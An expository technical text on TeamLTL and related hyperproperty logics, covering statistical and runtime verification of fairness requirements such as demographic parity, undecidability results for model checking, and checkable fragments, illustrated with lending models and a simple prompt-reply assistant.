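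(a ∧ y ∧ ∼⊥) ∨ (a ∧ y ∧ ∼⊥) ∨ (a ∧ y ∧ ∼⊥) ∨ ⊤

Each ∼⊥ requires its part to contain at least one trace. The formula is true of the unequal log and false of the equal one, but it counts up to a fixed number and doesn't express a rate, like the formulas with numbered applications. Gutsfeld and colleagues prove that model checking is highly undecidable for one of their branching-time logics with ⊘. Formulas in that logic can specify how the traces line up in time, and it has no probabilistic atoms, so the result doesn't settle how hard model checking would be for a weighted TeamLTL.

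A Markov chain gives a probability distribution over traces, so we could evaluate y ⊥⊥ a on the labels at each step. For the one-step lending model, this takes only the probabilities of the four combinations of y and a. Over many steps, G(y ⊥⊥ a) would mean that approvals are independent of group membership at every step, and F(y ⊥⊥ a) that they are independent at some step.

The formula with F is already hard to check. In 2015 Akshay, Antonopoulos and colleagues studied whether a Markov chain ever reaches a step at which it is in a given state with probability exactly r. They showed that this question is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, a question about sequences of numbers that had already been open for decades. To turn their question into one about lending, let a coin toss put half the applicants in group a. For them, y is true whenever the Markov chain is in the given state, and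 for everyone else, y is true with probability r at every step. Counting from the step after the coin toss, F(y ⊥⊥ a) is true exactly when the probability of being in the given state equals r at some step. A general algorithm for checking even this short formula would therefore solve the Skolem problem.

### Logics that already have probabilities

Several extensions of the named-trace approach include probabilities from the start. Ahmadian and Torfah survey them. HyperPCTL, which Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour introduced in 2018, extends a probabilistic temporal logic with quantifiers over states. Suppose that a Markov chain has one starting state for applicants in group a, with the label a, and another for everyone else, with the label b. From each, the chain randomly picks an applicant and then a decision. Demographic parity with a tolerance ε is then:

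∀s ∀s′. (a_s ∧ b_s′) → |P(F y_s) − P(F y_s′)| ≤ ε

For a finite Markov chain with known probabilities, an algorithm can calculate the two groups' probabilities and compare them. PHL, from 2020, also covers systems that make some choices without fixed probabilities, such as which loan officer handles an application. Its formulas can quantify over the strategies for making those choices, but model checking for PHL is undecidable in general.

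Ahmadian and Torfah's own logic, QHL (Quantitative Hyper-Logic), dates from August 2026. Instead of asking whether all traces or some trace meet a condition, its quantifiers calculate an average, a maximum or a minimum over traces, and they can restrict the calculation to traces that satisfy a condition. In slightly adapted notation, the gap in demographic parity is:

|𝔼π where a_π. [y_π] − 𝔼π′ where ¬a_π′. [y_π′]|

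Here 𝔼 is the average over the system's probability distribution, and [y_π] is 1 if the lender approves the application and 0 otherwise. The value is 0.5 for the unequal log and 0 for the equal one. For equal opportunity, we add q to both conditions. The value of a QHL formula is a number, which we compare with a threshold such as 0.05. HyperLTL is a special case, in which ∀ becomes a minimum of zeros and ones and ∃ becomes a maximum.

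Nobody can write down the exact Markov chain for a large learned system, so Ahmadian and Torfah estimate the value by running the system many times, which requires no access to its internals.

### How many applications are enough?

The eight decisions in the unequal log clearly violate parity, but such a small sample is very weak evidence of how the lender behaves in general. If a lender approved each applicant with probability 50%, regardless of group, about 29% of logs of this size would still have a gap of 50 percentage points or more in one direction or the other.

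For averages, Ahmadian and Torfah use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one. When each value is between 0 and 1, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if the number N of independent samples satisfies:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose we want to estimate the gap between two approval rates to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. The errors in the two rates can add up, so each rate must be accurate to within 2.5 points. Each estimate may also fail with probability at most 2.5%, so that the total chance of failure is at most 5%. This gives:

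N ≥ ln(2/0.025) / (2 × 0.025²) = 4.382 / 0.00125 ≈ 3,506

We need 3,506 applications from each group, or 7,012 in total. If the estimated gap is then 12 points, the true gap is between 7 and 17 points with 95% confidence. We could conclude that the gap exceeds a limit of 5 points, but not whether it exceeds a limit of 10.

Increasing precision requires many more applications than increasing confidence does. Estimating the gap to within 1 point instead of 5 takes 25 times as many applications, or 87,641 per group. Keeping the 5-point margin but reducing the chance of failure from 5% to one in ten billion takes only 19,530 per group. Small groups also increase the total needed. If 10% of applicants belong to group a and we can't choose who applies, we need about 35,000 applications to get 3,506 from that group.

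The general algorithm for QHL divides the permitted error in the same way but sets aside half of each chance of failure for quantifiers nested inside, even where there are none. For this formula, it would need 4,061 applications per group. Ahmadian and Torfah's examples come from security and privacy, and they don't report an experiment on fairness. Some of the examples need far more samples because they nest an average inside a maximum. In one, they estimate the chance that an attacker's best single guess matches a user's password, so the tool must estimate a separate average for each guess it tries. With word lists of 10,000 words, it used about 17 million samples, took 142 seconds and estimated the chance as 0.188, when the true value was 0.185. With lists of 10¹² words, it used about 37 million samples and took 322 seconds.

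Demographic parity between two groups avoids this difficulty because it uses only averages. A stricter requirement, such as a limit on the largest gap for any combination of age, gender and postcode, would need the maximum again.

Sampling suits parity much better than non-interference. An event with probability 1 in 100,000 barely affects an approval rate, so missing it does no harm. But a single pair of runs can violate non-interference, however rare that pair is. Ahmadian and Torfah found cases in which their own tool reported that the system satisfied the requirement because the violation was too rare to appear in the samples. MCHyper, a model checker for HyperLTL, correctly reported the violation in those cases.

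### Sampling until the answer is clear

Choosing the sample size in advance is wasteful if the gap is large, and the sample may be too small if the gap is close to the limit. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) introduced VeriFair, a tool that keeps sampling until it can decide. Users supply a classifier and a population model, a program that generates random applicants. VeriFair runs the classifier on applicants from each group and maintains an interval around each approval rate. It stops when the intervals are narrow enough to prove or disprove the requirement.

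Hoeffding's inequality doesn't justify this procedure. It applies to one estimate with a fixed number of samples, and somebody who checks after every sample has many chances to stop at a misleading moment. Bastani and colleagues use a different bound that stays valid whenever the procedure stops. After n samples, the error is at most:

√((3/5 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + 5/9 · ln(24/δ)) / n)

With 3,506 samples and δ = 0.025, the interval's half-width is about 4.3 points, compared with 2.5 for Hoeffding's inequality. It is wider because it has to remain valid whenever sampling stops.

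VeriFair measures demographic parity as a ratio between approval rates instead of a difference. This follows the "80% rule", a guideline in American employment law, under which the rate of job offers to minority candidates should be at least 80% of the rate for majority candidates. In the unequal log, this ratio is one third.

Bastani and colleagues compared VeriFair with FairSquare, an earlier tool that calculates probabilities by a form of numerical integration. On 39 small problems, VeriFair was faster on 30 and finished all of them within 200 seconds, allowing a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. FairSquare failed to finish four within a 900-second limit. It could handle only tiny networks, because its running time depends on the classifier's internal structure. VeriFair only runs the classifier, so its running time depends on how long each run takes.

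VeriFair was also tested on a larger system of neural networks, with about 16 million parameters in total, that generated sketches and classified them. The requirement, a form of equal opportunity, was that the classifier should recognise drawings of dogs by people outside the United States nearly as often as those by Americans. With an allowed chance of error of 1 in 100,000, VeriFair needed 14,000 samples and about five minutes. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10 billion doubled the samples needed to 28,000.

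Verification was hardest when the classifier only just met or only just failed the requirement. The classifier recognized drawings from outside the United States at about 59% of the rate for American ones. VeriFair took 84 hours when Bastani and colleagues set the required ratio to 60%, and it hadn't finished after 96 hours when they set it to 59%. If the true ratio equals the limit exactly, no number of samples can show whether the classifier meets the requirement.

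Every result also depends on the population model. If the generated applicants differ from the people who actually apply, VeriFair can certify a lender that is unfair in practice. Where no population model is available, Bastani and colleagues suggest running the tool on real applicants as they arrive, although an unfair lender might then operate for some time before the tool detects it.

### Monitoring decisions as they happen

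Runtime monitors for fairness take this approach. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) combines and extends methods that the group had published from 2023 onwards. The monitor observes a single long sequence of decisions. After each decision, it updates an interval estimate, with a confidence level, of a fairness measure such as the difference between two groups' approval rates. In experiments on lending and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

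A monitor can offer two kinds of guarantee about its intervals. With a pointwise guarantee of 95%, the interval at any given moment contains the true value with probability at least 95%. But a monitor that runs for years produces many intervals, and some of them will probably be wrong. With a uniform guarantee of 95%, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval, present and future, is right. Uniform intervals are wider, but they are safer for someone who plans to act on the first alarm.

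The monitor doesn't need the lender's probabilities in advance, but it assumes that the decisions come from a Markov chain. If it observes only part of each state, for example the applicant's group but not the credit score, it needs stronger assumptions. The chain must have settled into its long-run behaviour, and the monitor needs an upper limit on how long the starting state noticeably affects the chain. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) extends monitoring to fairness measures that vary over time, where decisions can change the population, for example when a refusal lowers someone's credit score.

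Without such assumptions, a monitor can assess only past decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an overview of fairness at runtime, explains that fairness of outcomes is then easy to monitor over a finite period but impossible to monitor over an infinite one. The monitor can calculate the rates so far with simple arithmetic, but later decisions can always change them.

These monitors also need more than the finite automata traditionally used to monitor temporal requirements. These automata have only finitely many states, so they can't keep totals. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) describes the statistical checks that fairness requires as beyond such automata. The same obstacle prevents a single TeamLTL formula from comparing rates in numbered logs of every length.

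One solution is a specification language with rates built in. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, added probability operators to RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. With y for approval and a for the group, demographic parity takes one line:

trigger abs(y.prob(given: a) − y.prob(given: ¬a)) > ε

The monitor raises an alarm whenever the observed gap exceeds ε. It can compute the rates over the whole history or a recent window. When data are scarce, users can pull the estimates towards a value they choose in advance, which reduces false alarms from logs as short as the unequal one.

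Some fairness requirements combine rates with time. COMPAS, a tool used by American courts, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The monitor testing it for equalised odds has to wait to find out whether each person reoffends within two years. The part of this requirement that compares true positive rates took 30 lines in the original language and takes 13 with the new operators.

Baumeister and colleagues also applied the tool to content moderation on the Google Play store in December 2025, using a public database that European law requires large platforms to fill. They compared how often the store moderated content automatically in different languages. The rate stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English, but for German it often fell below 80% on working days and came close to 100% at weekends. They suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators, so the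 quality of moderation could depend on the language and the day of the week.

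## Why unrestricted negation makes checking undecidable

Sampling can miss a rare pair of runs that violates non-interference. The alternative is to check the requirement on a transition system that describes every possible run. The TeamLTL formulas for non-interference and non-inference use Boolean negation (∼), the subteam quantifier A or inclusion atoms (⊆). No algorithm can check every formula that combines ∼ with splitjunctions, and this remains true even when most uses of ∼ are removed.

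### Degrees of undecidability

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. An algorithm can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but it can't confirm every case where a program runs forever, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later.

The class Σ⁰₁ contains the problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can always confirm. *The Complexity of Second-order HyperLTL* (Frenkel, Regaud and Zimmermann, 2023) defines the class by sentences that begin "there are numbers such that" and end with a condition that a simple calculation can check. For the halting problem, one such number is the step at which the program stops. The class also contains the question of whether any finite system satisfies a given HyperLTL formula, because HyperLTL model checking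 is decidable and an algorithm can test finite systems one by one until one passes.

A Σ¹₁ sentence begins "there is a set of numbers such that" and can then quantify freely over numbers. For example, such a sentence can express whether a program that sometimes chooses between two next instructions has a run that executes a particular instruction b infinitely often. A set of numbers can encode an infinite run, but verifying the run means checking infinitely many steps. No algorithm can confirm all the "yes" answers, or all the "no" answers.

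A problem is hard for a class if an algorithm can translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The halting problem is Σ⁰₁-complete, and the question about instruction b is Σ¹₁-complete.

Deciding whether a sentence of second-order arithmetic is true is harder than either. Such sentences are about numbers and sets of numbers, and they can alternate between "for every set" and "there is a set" any number of times. Third-order arithmetic adds sets of sets of numbers. It can express the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of sets of numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all sets of numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute this hypothesis.

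Model checking for extensions of TeamLTL reaches all four levels:

| Level | A question at this level | TeamLTL model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Σ⁰₁ | Does this program ever stop? | With ⊆ and ⊘, at least this hard |
| Σ¹₁ | Can this program, choosing freely at some steps, execute b infinitely often? | With ⊆, ⊘ and one A, at least this hard |
| Second-order arithmetic | Is this sentence about sets of numbers true? | With ∼, on eventually periodic traces only, exactly this hard |
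| Third-order arithmetic | Is this sentence about sets of sets of numbers true? | With ∼, exactly this hard |

### Turning arithmetic into model checking

Lück proved in 2020 that model checking for TeamLTL with ∼ is equivalent to truth in third-order arithmetic, meaning that an algorithm can translate each problem into the other. The same is true of satisfiability, the question of whether some team satisfies a given formula.

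Translating model checking into arithmetic is fairly direct. If we number the propositions, we can represent a trace as the set of pairs (j, k) for which proposition k is true at step j. We can encode each pair as a single number, so a trace is a set of numbers and a team is a set of such sets. Each clause in the definition of truth becomes a statement of arithmetic. For a splitjunction, the statement begins "there are two sets of sets whose union is the team".

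The other direction shows that model checking really is this hard. Given a sentence of third-order arithmetic, Lück constructs a finite system and a formula such that the system satisfies the formula exactly when the sentence is true. If we count steps from the state after the initial one, as before, and let p be a proposition, the encoding is:

- A number n is a trace on which p is on only at step n.
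- A set of numbers is a trace on which p is on at exactly the steps in the set. For the even numbers, p is on at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on.
- A set of sets of numbers is a team of such traces.

Two states, one with p true and one with p false, are enough to generate every set of numbers if each state can follow itself or the other. Lück's system has a separate branch for each variable in the sentence, and a proposition marks each branch. At first, each branch contains traces for all the values its variable could have. The formula then fixes the variable's value by removing the traces for all other values.

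Splitjunctions remove the traces. Suppose x marks the branch for a variable and ψ is the rest of the formula. Then x ∨ ψ is true if we can put some of the traces from that branch in the left part of the split so that ψ holds of the remaining team. This acts as "there is a value of x such that ψ". Traces from other branches can't go in the left part, so the values of the other variables don't change. If the variable stands for a number or a set of numbers, extra conditions written with ∼ ensure that exactly one trace remains in its branch. If it stands for a set of sets, any number of traces can remain.

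We can write "for every value of x, ψ" as ∼(x ∨ ∼ψ), which means that no choice of traces to remove makes ψ false. The splitjunction ∨ expresses "there is", and ∼ turns this into "for every", so a formula can alternate between the two as often as the sentence does.

Comparing values relies on the clock that all traces share. In the branches for numbers, a proposition called "end" comes on one step after p and stays on. To express that the number x is less than the number y, we can write:

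F((x → end) ∧ (y → p))

For the numbers 3 and 5, this is true because at step 5 the trace for 5 has p on, while the trace for 3 has had "end" on since step 4. Similarly, F((x → p) ∧ (z → p)) means that the number x belongs to the set z, because p is on at the same step in both traces. The formula for a set of numbers belonging to a set of sets requires some trace in the team for the set of sets to match the set's own trace on p at every step.

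The logic has no built-in arithmetic, but a trace with three separate marks can represent a triple such as (2, 3, 5), and a team of these traces can represent the full table of correct sums. The translated sentence can then begin by requiring one set of triples that behaves like addition and another that behaves like multiplication.

Lück's translation turns the continuum hypothesis into a finite system and a formula that the system satisfies exactly when the hypothesis is true. No proof from the standard axioms of set theory can therefore settle whether the system satisfies the formula.

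### Why naming traces is easier

HyperLTL also alternates between "for every" and "there is", but its model checking is decidable, although it takes a great deal of computation. The difference is that each HyperLTL quantifier picks a single trace, whereas ∼ and ∨ together quantify over sets of traces. Lück also notes that TeamLTL with ∼ has formulas that only uncountable teams satisfy, while every satisfiable HyperLTL formula is true of some countable set of traces.

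Model checking becomes just as hard for logics with trace names once they can quantify over sets of traces. Beutner and colleagues added such quantifiers to HyperLTL in 2023, and Frenkel and colleagues proved that model checking the resulting logic is also equivalent to truth in third-order arithmetic. In *The Complexity of HyperQPTL* (2024), Regaud and Zimmermann proved the same for HyperQPTL⁺, which can attach a new proposition to any set of traces. *On the Expressive Power of TeamLTL and First-Order Team Logic over Hyperproperties* extends Lück's result to every logic between TeamLTL with ∼ and second-order logic, as long as an algorithm can translate between them.

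Giving up the shared clock can also make HyperLTL model checking undecidable. Regaud and Zimmermann (2025), in *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts*, study two ways of letting named traces advance at different speeds. Either one makes model checking equivalent to truth in second-order arithmetic, which they attribute to finite systems being able to have uncountably many traces. Satisfiability for the same logics is only Σ¹₁-complete, because every satisfiable formula is satisfied by some countable set of traces.

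### Two restrictions that don't help

Lück's result for model checking still holds if we allow only the temporal operator F and never put one F inside another. Ordinary LTL needs at least two levels of nesting to reach its full complexity. Formulas without X are also just as hard to check, even though Lück proves that their truth value stays the same if we repeat a step on all traces at once.

Another option is to consider only traces that eventually repeat, which an algorithm can store as a finite beginning and a finite loop. In ordinary LTL, this restriction doesn't change the result, because a system that violates a formula always has an eventually repeating trace that violates it. In TeamLTL with ∼, the restriction lowers the problem's complexity only to that of truth in second-order arithmetic, which is still undecidable.

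The problem is easier when restricted to traces that eventually repeat, because there are only countably many of them and we can number them. A team is then a list of traces, and splitting it means choosing a set of positions in the list, so quantifying over subteams requires only sets of numbers, not sets of sets. The problem is still undecidable because the list can be infinite. Checking a finite system with only countably many traces is no harder, since Lück shows that all its traces eventually repeat.

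### Counting with traces

Lück suggested that sensibly restricting ∼ might give fragments that are easier to check. Virtema and colleagues pursued this idea in 2021 and found that even very little negation makes model checking undecidable. They translate questions about counter machines into model-checking problems.

A counter machine is a very simple computer. The one used here has a numbered list of instructions and three counters that hold natural numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or pick the next instruction based on whether the counter is zero. After adding or subtracting, the machine may have a choice between two next instructions. Machines of this kind can carry out any computation.

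A team T encodes a run of the machine, with one time step for each step of the run. At each step, a proposition that is true on all traces gives the current instruction. Each counter has its own proposition c. Removing the first k steps from every trace in T gives the team T[k,∞), and the counter's value at step k is the number of different traces in T[k,∞) on which c is true at the start.

This way of counting has a flaw. Suppose the machine adds 1 to a counter twice and then leaves it alone. We might encode this with two traces, t and u:

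| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c on trace t | Off | On | On | On |
| c on trace u | Off | Off | On | On |
| Different traces with c on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From step 2 onwards, t and u are identical. Because a team is a set, they become one trace once we cut off the first two steps, and the counter drops from 2 to 1. A dummy proposition d can keep them distinct if it stays true in t and false in u. But the formula doesn't force d to do this, so the machine is lossy, meaning its counters can lose value at any time.

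Virtema and colleagues therefore write a formula that allows losses but no unauthorised gains. For a counter that must not increase, the condition is c ∨ X ¬c, which means that c can't come on where it is currently off. For an instruction that adds 1, it is:

(same ∧ ¬c ∧ X c) ∨ (c ∨ X ¬c)

Here "same" means that all traces in that part of the team are identical from now on. At most one trace can therefore switch c on, so the counter rises by at most 1.

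The test for zero uses an inclusion atom. If the machine goes to instruction j when the counter is zero and to instruction j′ otherwise, the condition is:

X(¬c ∧ j) ⊘ (⊤ ⊆ c ∧ X j′)

In a non-empty team, ⊤ ⊆ c means that c is on in at least one trace, so the counter isn't zero. A formula can't express this without the atom or some form of ∼, because TeamLTL with ⊘ is downward closed. The operator ⊘ is also essential because it makes the whole team follow the same instruction, whereas a splitjunction would let different traces follow different ones.

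The formula then selects a subteam that encodes a legal run in which instruction b occurs infinitely often, and leaves the remaining traces in another part. Inclusion atoms are needed here too, to ensure that the subteam isn't empty, since the empty team would satisfy all the other conditions and every machine would pass. All the difficulty is in the formula, because the transition system is simple. For a machine with ten instructions, it has about 160 states, any of which can follow any other.

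The system satisfies the formula exactly when the lossy machine has a run that executes b infinitely often. Deciding whether such a run exists is Σ⁰₁-complete, so model checking for TeamLTL with ⊆ and ⊘ is Σ⁰₁-hard, even without ∼.

This question about infinite runs is only as hard as the halting problem because a finite part of a lossy run can prove that the answer is "yes". Suppose the machine executes b twice, and no counter is lower the second time than the first. The machine can then lose the excess and repeat the same steps forever. Every run that executes b infinitely often contains two such executions, because in any infinite sequence of triples of natural numbers, some triple is at least as large in all three places as an earlier one.

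### Exact counters with one subteam quantifier

Adding a single A is enough to prevent losses. For a machine with one counter, the extra condition would be:

A(same ⊘ G F((⊤ ⊆ c ∧ ⊥ ⊆ c) ⊘ (⊤ ⊆ d ∧ ⊥ ⊆ d)))

In every subteam, either all traces are identical forever, or at infinitely many steps some two traces differ in c or d. Two different traces can therefore never become identical. In the example, t and u would have to keep differing in d, so the counter would correctly read 2. The rest of the formula can then require each counter to keep its exact value unless an instruction changes it.

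With exact counters, deciding whether some run executes b infinitely often is Σ¹₁-complete. The argument about repeating part of a run no longer works, because the machine can't discard the excess. Model checking for TeamLTL with ⊆, ⊘ and A is therefore Σ¹₁-hard, even for formulas that contain A only once. Since A φ is equivalent to ∼(⊤ ∨ ∼φ), a very limited use of ∼ alongside ⊆ and ⊘ is enough to make the problem this hard.

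Both results are lower bounds, so the exact difficulty could be greater. The overview by Krebs and colleagues gives no matching upper bound for TeamLTL with ⊘ and generalised atoms.

### Which requirements need the hard operators

Non-inference relies on the same inclusion atom as the counter-machine proof:

G((i, o, s) ⊆ (i, o, ¬s))

The set-based fairness condition, (q, a, y) ⊆ (q, ¬a, y), also uses it. Both conditions require a matching run to exist, and the ability to express existence makes the zero test possible.

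We can't avoid this by finding a downward closed formula for non-inference, because removing runs from a system can break the requirement. Replacing ⊆ with simpler operators doesn't help either. Virtema and colleagues showed that ⊘, Å and ∼⊥ can together express every generalised atom, including inclusion. Checking is therefore undecidable for that language too, even though it uses ∼ only to state that a team isn't empty.

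The proof relies on both ⊘ and ⊆, so it doesn't show that checking is undecidable for a language with inclusion atoms alone. But the formulas for robustness and observational determinism use ⊘ to require that all runs in some part of a team have the same output. Checking is therefore undecidable for a language that can express these requirements and non-inference and allows unrestricted use of both operators.

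Whether model checking is decidable for plain TeamLTL, without any of the added operators, is an open question. The obstacle is the splitjunction, because a checking algorithm would have to split a team that may be uncountable into suitable parts, and there may be no finite system that generates those parts. For example, one part could consist of a single trace on which p is true only at the square-numbered steps (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). If a finite system generates only one trace, that trace must eventually repeat, so it can't be this one. Krebs and colleagues add that a formula such as G(φ ∨ ψ) can require infinitely many splits, one for each step.

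### Settling individual formulas

No single algorithm can settle every case, but many individual formulas are easy to check, including the one for non-inference. At step k, the truth of the atom (i, o, s) ⊆ (i, o, ¬s) depends only on which states the system can be in after k steps. This set determines the set at the next step. A system with N states has at most 2^N such sets, so the sequence eventually repeats, and an algorithm can check the atom on each set until it does. For an assistant that always sends Alice's current bit to Bob, the set of possible states is the same at every step. It includes states with the reply and Alice's bit both on, but none with the reply on and her bit off, so a single check shows that the requirement fails.

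Non-interference is an even clearer case. One way to write it is:

A(F(⊤ ⊆ i ∧ ⊥ ⊆ i) ⊘ G(o ⊘ ¬o))

This formula contains all three operators from the Σ¹₁-hardness proof and looks much like the condition that makes the counters exact. But it compares only pairs of runs, so we can translate it into HyperLTL and check it on two copies of the system.

Checking any formula is also decidable on a system with finitely many traces, because an algorithm can try every way of splitting them. The one-step lending model has at most eight traces and therefore at most 256 subteams, but this method quickly becomes impractical for longer runs. For example, if the assistant is deterministic, every conversation ends after ten steps, and Bob and Alice each send one bit per step, there are about a million traces, and the number of subteams has more than 315,000 digits.

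Useful tools can exist even for highly undecidable logics. Beutner and colleagues built a prototype for part of their extension of HyperLTL with sets of traces. It handles formulas in which each set is the smallest one that meets a given condition, so it can start with a few traces and keep adding those that the condition requires. Frenkel and colleagues report that it can check examples involving distributed computing and common knowledge (everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). They also prove that model checking for this part of the logic is equivalent to truth in second-order arithmetic, so the tool can't succeed on every input.

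It is also undecidable whether a formula with ⊆ and ⊘ is 1-coherent, meaning that we could check it on each trace separately, as Virtema and colleagues prove. An algorithm for this would also decide whether such formulas are satisfiable, and the counter-machine argument shows that no algorithm can do that. We can therefore guarantee that a formula is checkable only by restricting its syntax or by proving separately that it has a suitable property.

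## Restricted forms that can be checked on a system model

TeamLTL can be checked on a system model if we give up some of its expressive power. One option is to drop the splitjunction, which still leaves a logic that can express non-inference and many other requirements on all runs at once. Non-interference needs the splitjunction, which the quantifier A uses implicitly, but it compares only two runs, so a different algorithm can check it. Other restricted forms limit what may follow G, or let each run keep its own clock.

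### Formulas without splitjunctions

If a formula contains no splitjunction, every part of it applies to the whole team, moved forward by some number of steps. Krebs and colleagues use this to replace the team with a single artificial trace. Let S_k be the set of states that the system can be in after k steps. At step k, the trace has the proposition p if p is true in every state of S_k, a new proposition p̄ if p is false in every state of S_k, and neither otherwise. They then replace each ¬p in the formula with p̄. The system satisfies the original formula in TeamLTL exactly when the artificial trace satisfies the new one in ordinary LTL. For example, the system satisfies F p exactly when there is a step k at which p is true in every state of S_k.

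The sets can take a long time to repeat. Suppose the initial state leads into six separate loops with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 states. This system has 42 states, but its sets repeat only every 30,030 steps. An algorithm that stored all the sets could need too much memory.

The algorithm of Krebs and colleagues stores only the current set, which takes one bit for each state of the system, and one state of a Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if the machine can visit accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The algorithm guesses a combination of a set and an automaton state, then confirms that this combination occurs and later recurs, with a visit to an accepting state in between. The automaton can repeat that loop forever, so it accepts the trace.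 Model checking for this fragment is therefore in PSPACE, as it is for LTL.

Krebs and colleagues add that the algorithm also works with ∼ and other extensions, as long as the formula has no splitjunctions. On a single trace, ∼ becomes an ordinary "not" and ⊘ an ordinary "or". An atom such as dep(i; o) or (o, s) ⊆ (o, ¬s) becomes a new proposition, true at step k when the labels in S_k satisfy the atom. The same translation works for any generalised atom, including the robustness atom.

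Atoms with LTL formulas as arguments, such as dep(F i; F o), are harder to check because their arguments depend on the future. The runs left at step k are those that start from some state in S_k. For each combination of truth values, the algorithm can check whether one of these runs gives the arguments those values. This is an ordinary LTL check and needs only polynomial memory. The formula Å φ can be checked in the same way when φ is an LTL formula, so we can still apply "or" to individual runs, as in G Å(i → o).

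Some abbreviations contain a splitjunction when written out in full. The formula i → φ stands for ¬i ∨ φ, and A φ stands for ∼(⊤ ∨ ∼φ), so this fragment excludes the formula for non-interference.

### An example with four states

The assistant that repeats Bob's previous bit needs only four states, one for each combination of the current prompt bit and reply bit. We name the states by their labels, ∅, {i}, {o} and {i, o}. The system starts in ∅. From ∅ or {o}, where the prompt bit is off, it moves to ∅ or {i}. From {i} or {i, o}, where the prompt bit is on, it moves to {o} or {i, o}. As before, step 0 is the step after the initial state.

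| Step | Possible states | dep(i; o) | dep(i, X i; X o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | ∅ | True | True |
| 0 | ∅, {i} | True | True |
| 1 and later | All four | False | True |

The set of all four states leads back to itself, so three sets are enough to decide any formula in the fragment. G dep(i; o) is false because the states ∅ and {o}, both possible at step 1, have the same prompt bit but different reply bits. The formula dep(i; o) ∧ G dep(i, X i; X o), which also lets a reply depend on the previous prompt, is true. The algorithm checks the atom with X on pairs of consecutive states, where the current prompt bit always determines the next reply bit.

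We can sometimes avoid a splitjunction by adding memory to the system model. The earlier formula for observational determinism splits the runs according to the first prompt bit. If we instead add a proposition j that copies this bit and keeps its value for the rest of the run, G dep(j; o) expresses the same requirement without the split. Each stored bit at most doubles the number of states. Adding memory doesn't work for non-interference, because replies may depend on prompts of unlimited total length.

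### Formulas that compare a fixed number of runs

For a k-coherent formula, checking every subset of at most k traces is enough, so the translation into HyperLTL by Virtema and colleagues makes it checkable, even if it uses ∼. For non-interference, k is 2, and the full formula is:

∼(⊤ ∨ (G(i ⊘ ¬i) ∧ ∼G(o ⊘ ¬o)))

The splitjunction places each of the two trace names, π and π′, in the left part, the right part or both, which gives nine possibilities. ⊤ holds for any left part, so only the right part matters.

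| Names in the right part | G(i ⊘ ¬i) becomes | G(o ⊘ ¬o) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | True | True |
| π only | G(i_π ∨ ¬i_π), which is true | G(o_π ∨ ¬o_π), which is true |
| π′ only | G(i_π′ ∨ ¬i_π′), which is true | G(o_π′ ∨ ¬o_π′), which is true |
| π and π′ | G(i_π ↔ i_π′) | G(o_π ↔ o_π′) |

The right part of the splitjunction requires G(i ⊘ ¬i) to be true and G(o ⊘ ¬o) to be false. Only the last row allows this, so the splitjunction becomes G(i_π ↔ i_π′) ∧ ¬G(o_π ↔ o_π′). The ∼ in front negates this formula, and adding the quantifiers gives the usual HyperLTL formula for non-interference.

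To check this on the four-state assistant, we run two copies side by side, which gives 16 pairs of states. Both copies start in ∅ and stay in the same state as long as they receive the same prompts, so only four pairs need checking. The replies agree in all four. The assistant therefore satisfies non-interference, even though it violates G dep(i; o).

For a fixed k, model checking of k-coherent formulas is in EXPSPACE. The bound is this high because nested splitjunctions can make the HyperLTL formula exponentially longer. With two names, ten nested splitjunctions could produce about 4.2 million copies of the innermost formula.

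For a fixed formula, the problem is in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve using memory logarithmic in the input size. The algorithm follows a path through the combined system and stores only the current k states and a fixed amount of information about the formula. Deterministic algorithms can solve every problem in NL in polynomial time.

### Proving that a formula is k-coherent

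Since no algorithm can recognise k-coherent formulas in general, somebody who wants to use this method has to prove that their formula is one. A few rules cover most of the formulas for non-interference and robustness:

- p and ¬p are 1-coherent, and dependence atoms are 2-coherent.
- If φ and ψ are k-coherent, so are φ ∧ ψ, X φ and G φ.
- If φ is j-coherent and ψ is k-coherent, φ ⊘ ψ is (j + k)-coherent. We may need j runs to violate φ and k others to violate ψ.
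- If α is flat and φ is k-coherent, α ∨ φ is k-coherent. The runs that fail α have to go in the part for φ, and all others can go in the part for α.
- If φ is downward closed and ψ is k-coherent, A(φ → ψ) is k-coherent. If some subteam satisfies φ but not ψ, then at most k of its runs are enough to violate ψ. Those runs still satisfy φ because φ is downward closed.

The formula o ⊘ ¬o is 2-coherent because 1 + 1 = 2, so G(o ⊘ ¬o) is too. The rule for A applies to non-interference because the condition G(i ⊘ ¬i) is downward closed. H_d is also downward closed, so the rule applies to the robustness requirement A(H_d → G(o ⊘ ¬o)), which allows Bob's prompts to differ at up to d steps.

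For observational determinism, we can first rewrite the formula as:

(¬i ∨ G(o ⊘ ¬o)) ∧ (i ∨ G(o ⊘ ¬o))

Each side combines a flat formula with a 2-coherent one, so the whole formula is 2-coherent. We can rewrite the formula for an assistant with a public mode m in the same way.

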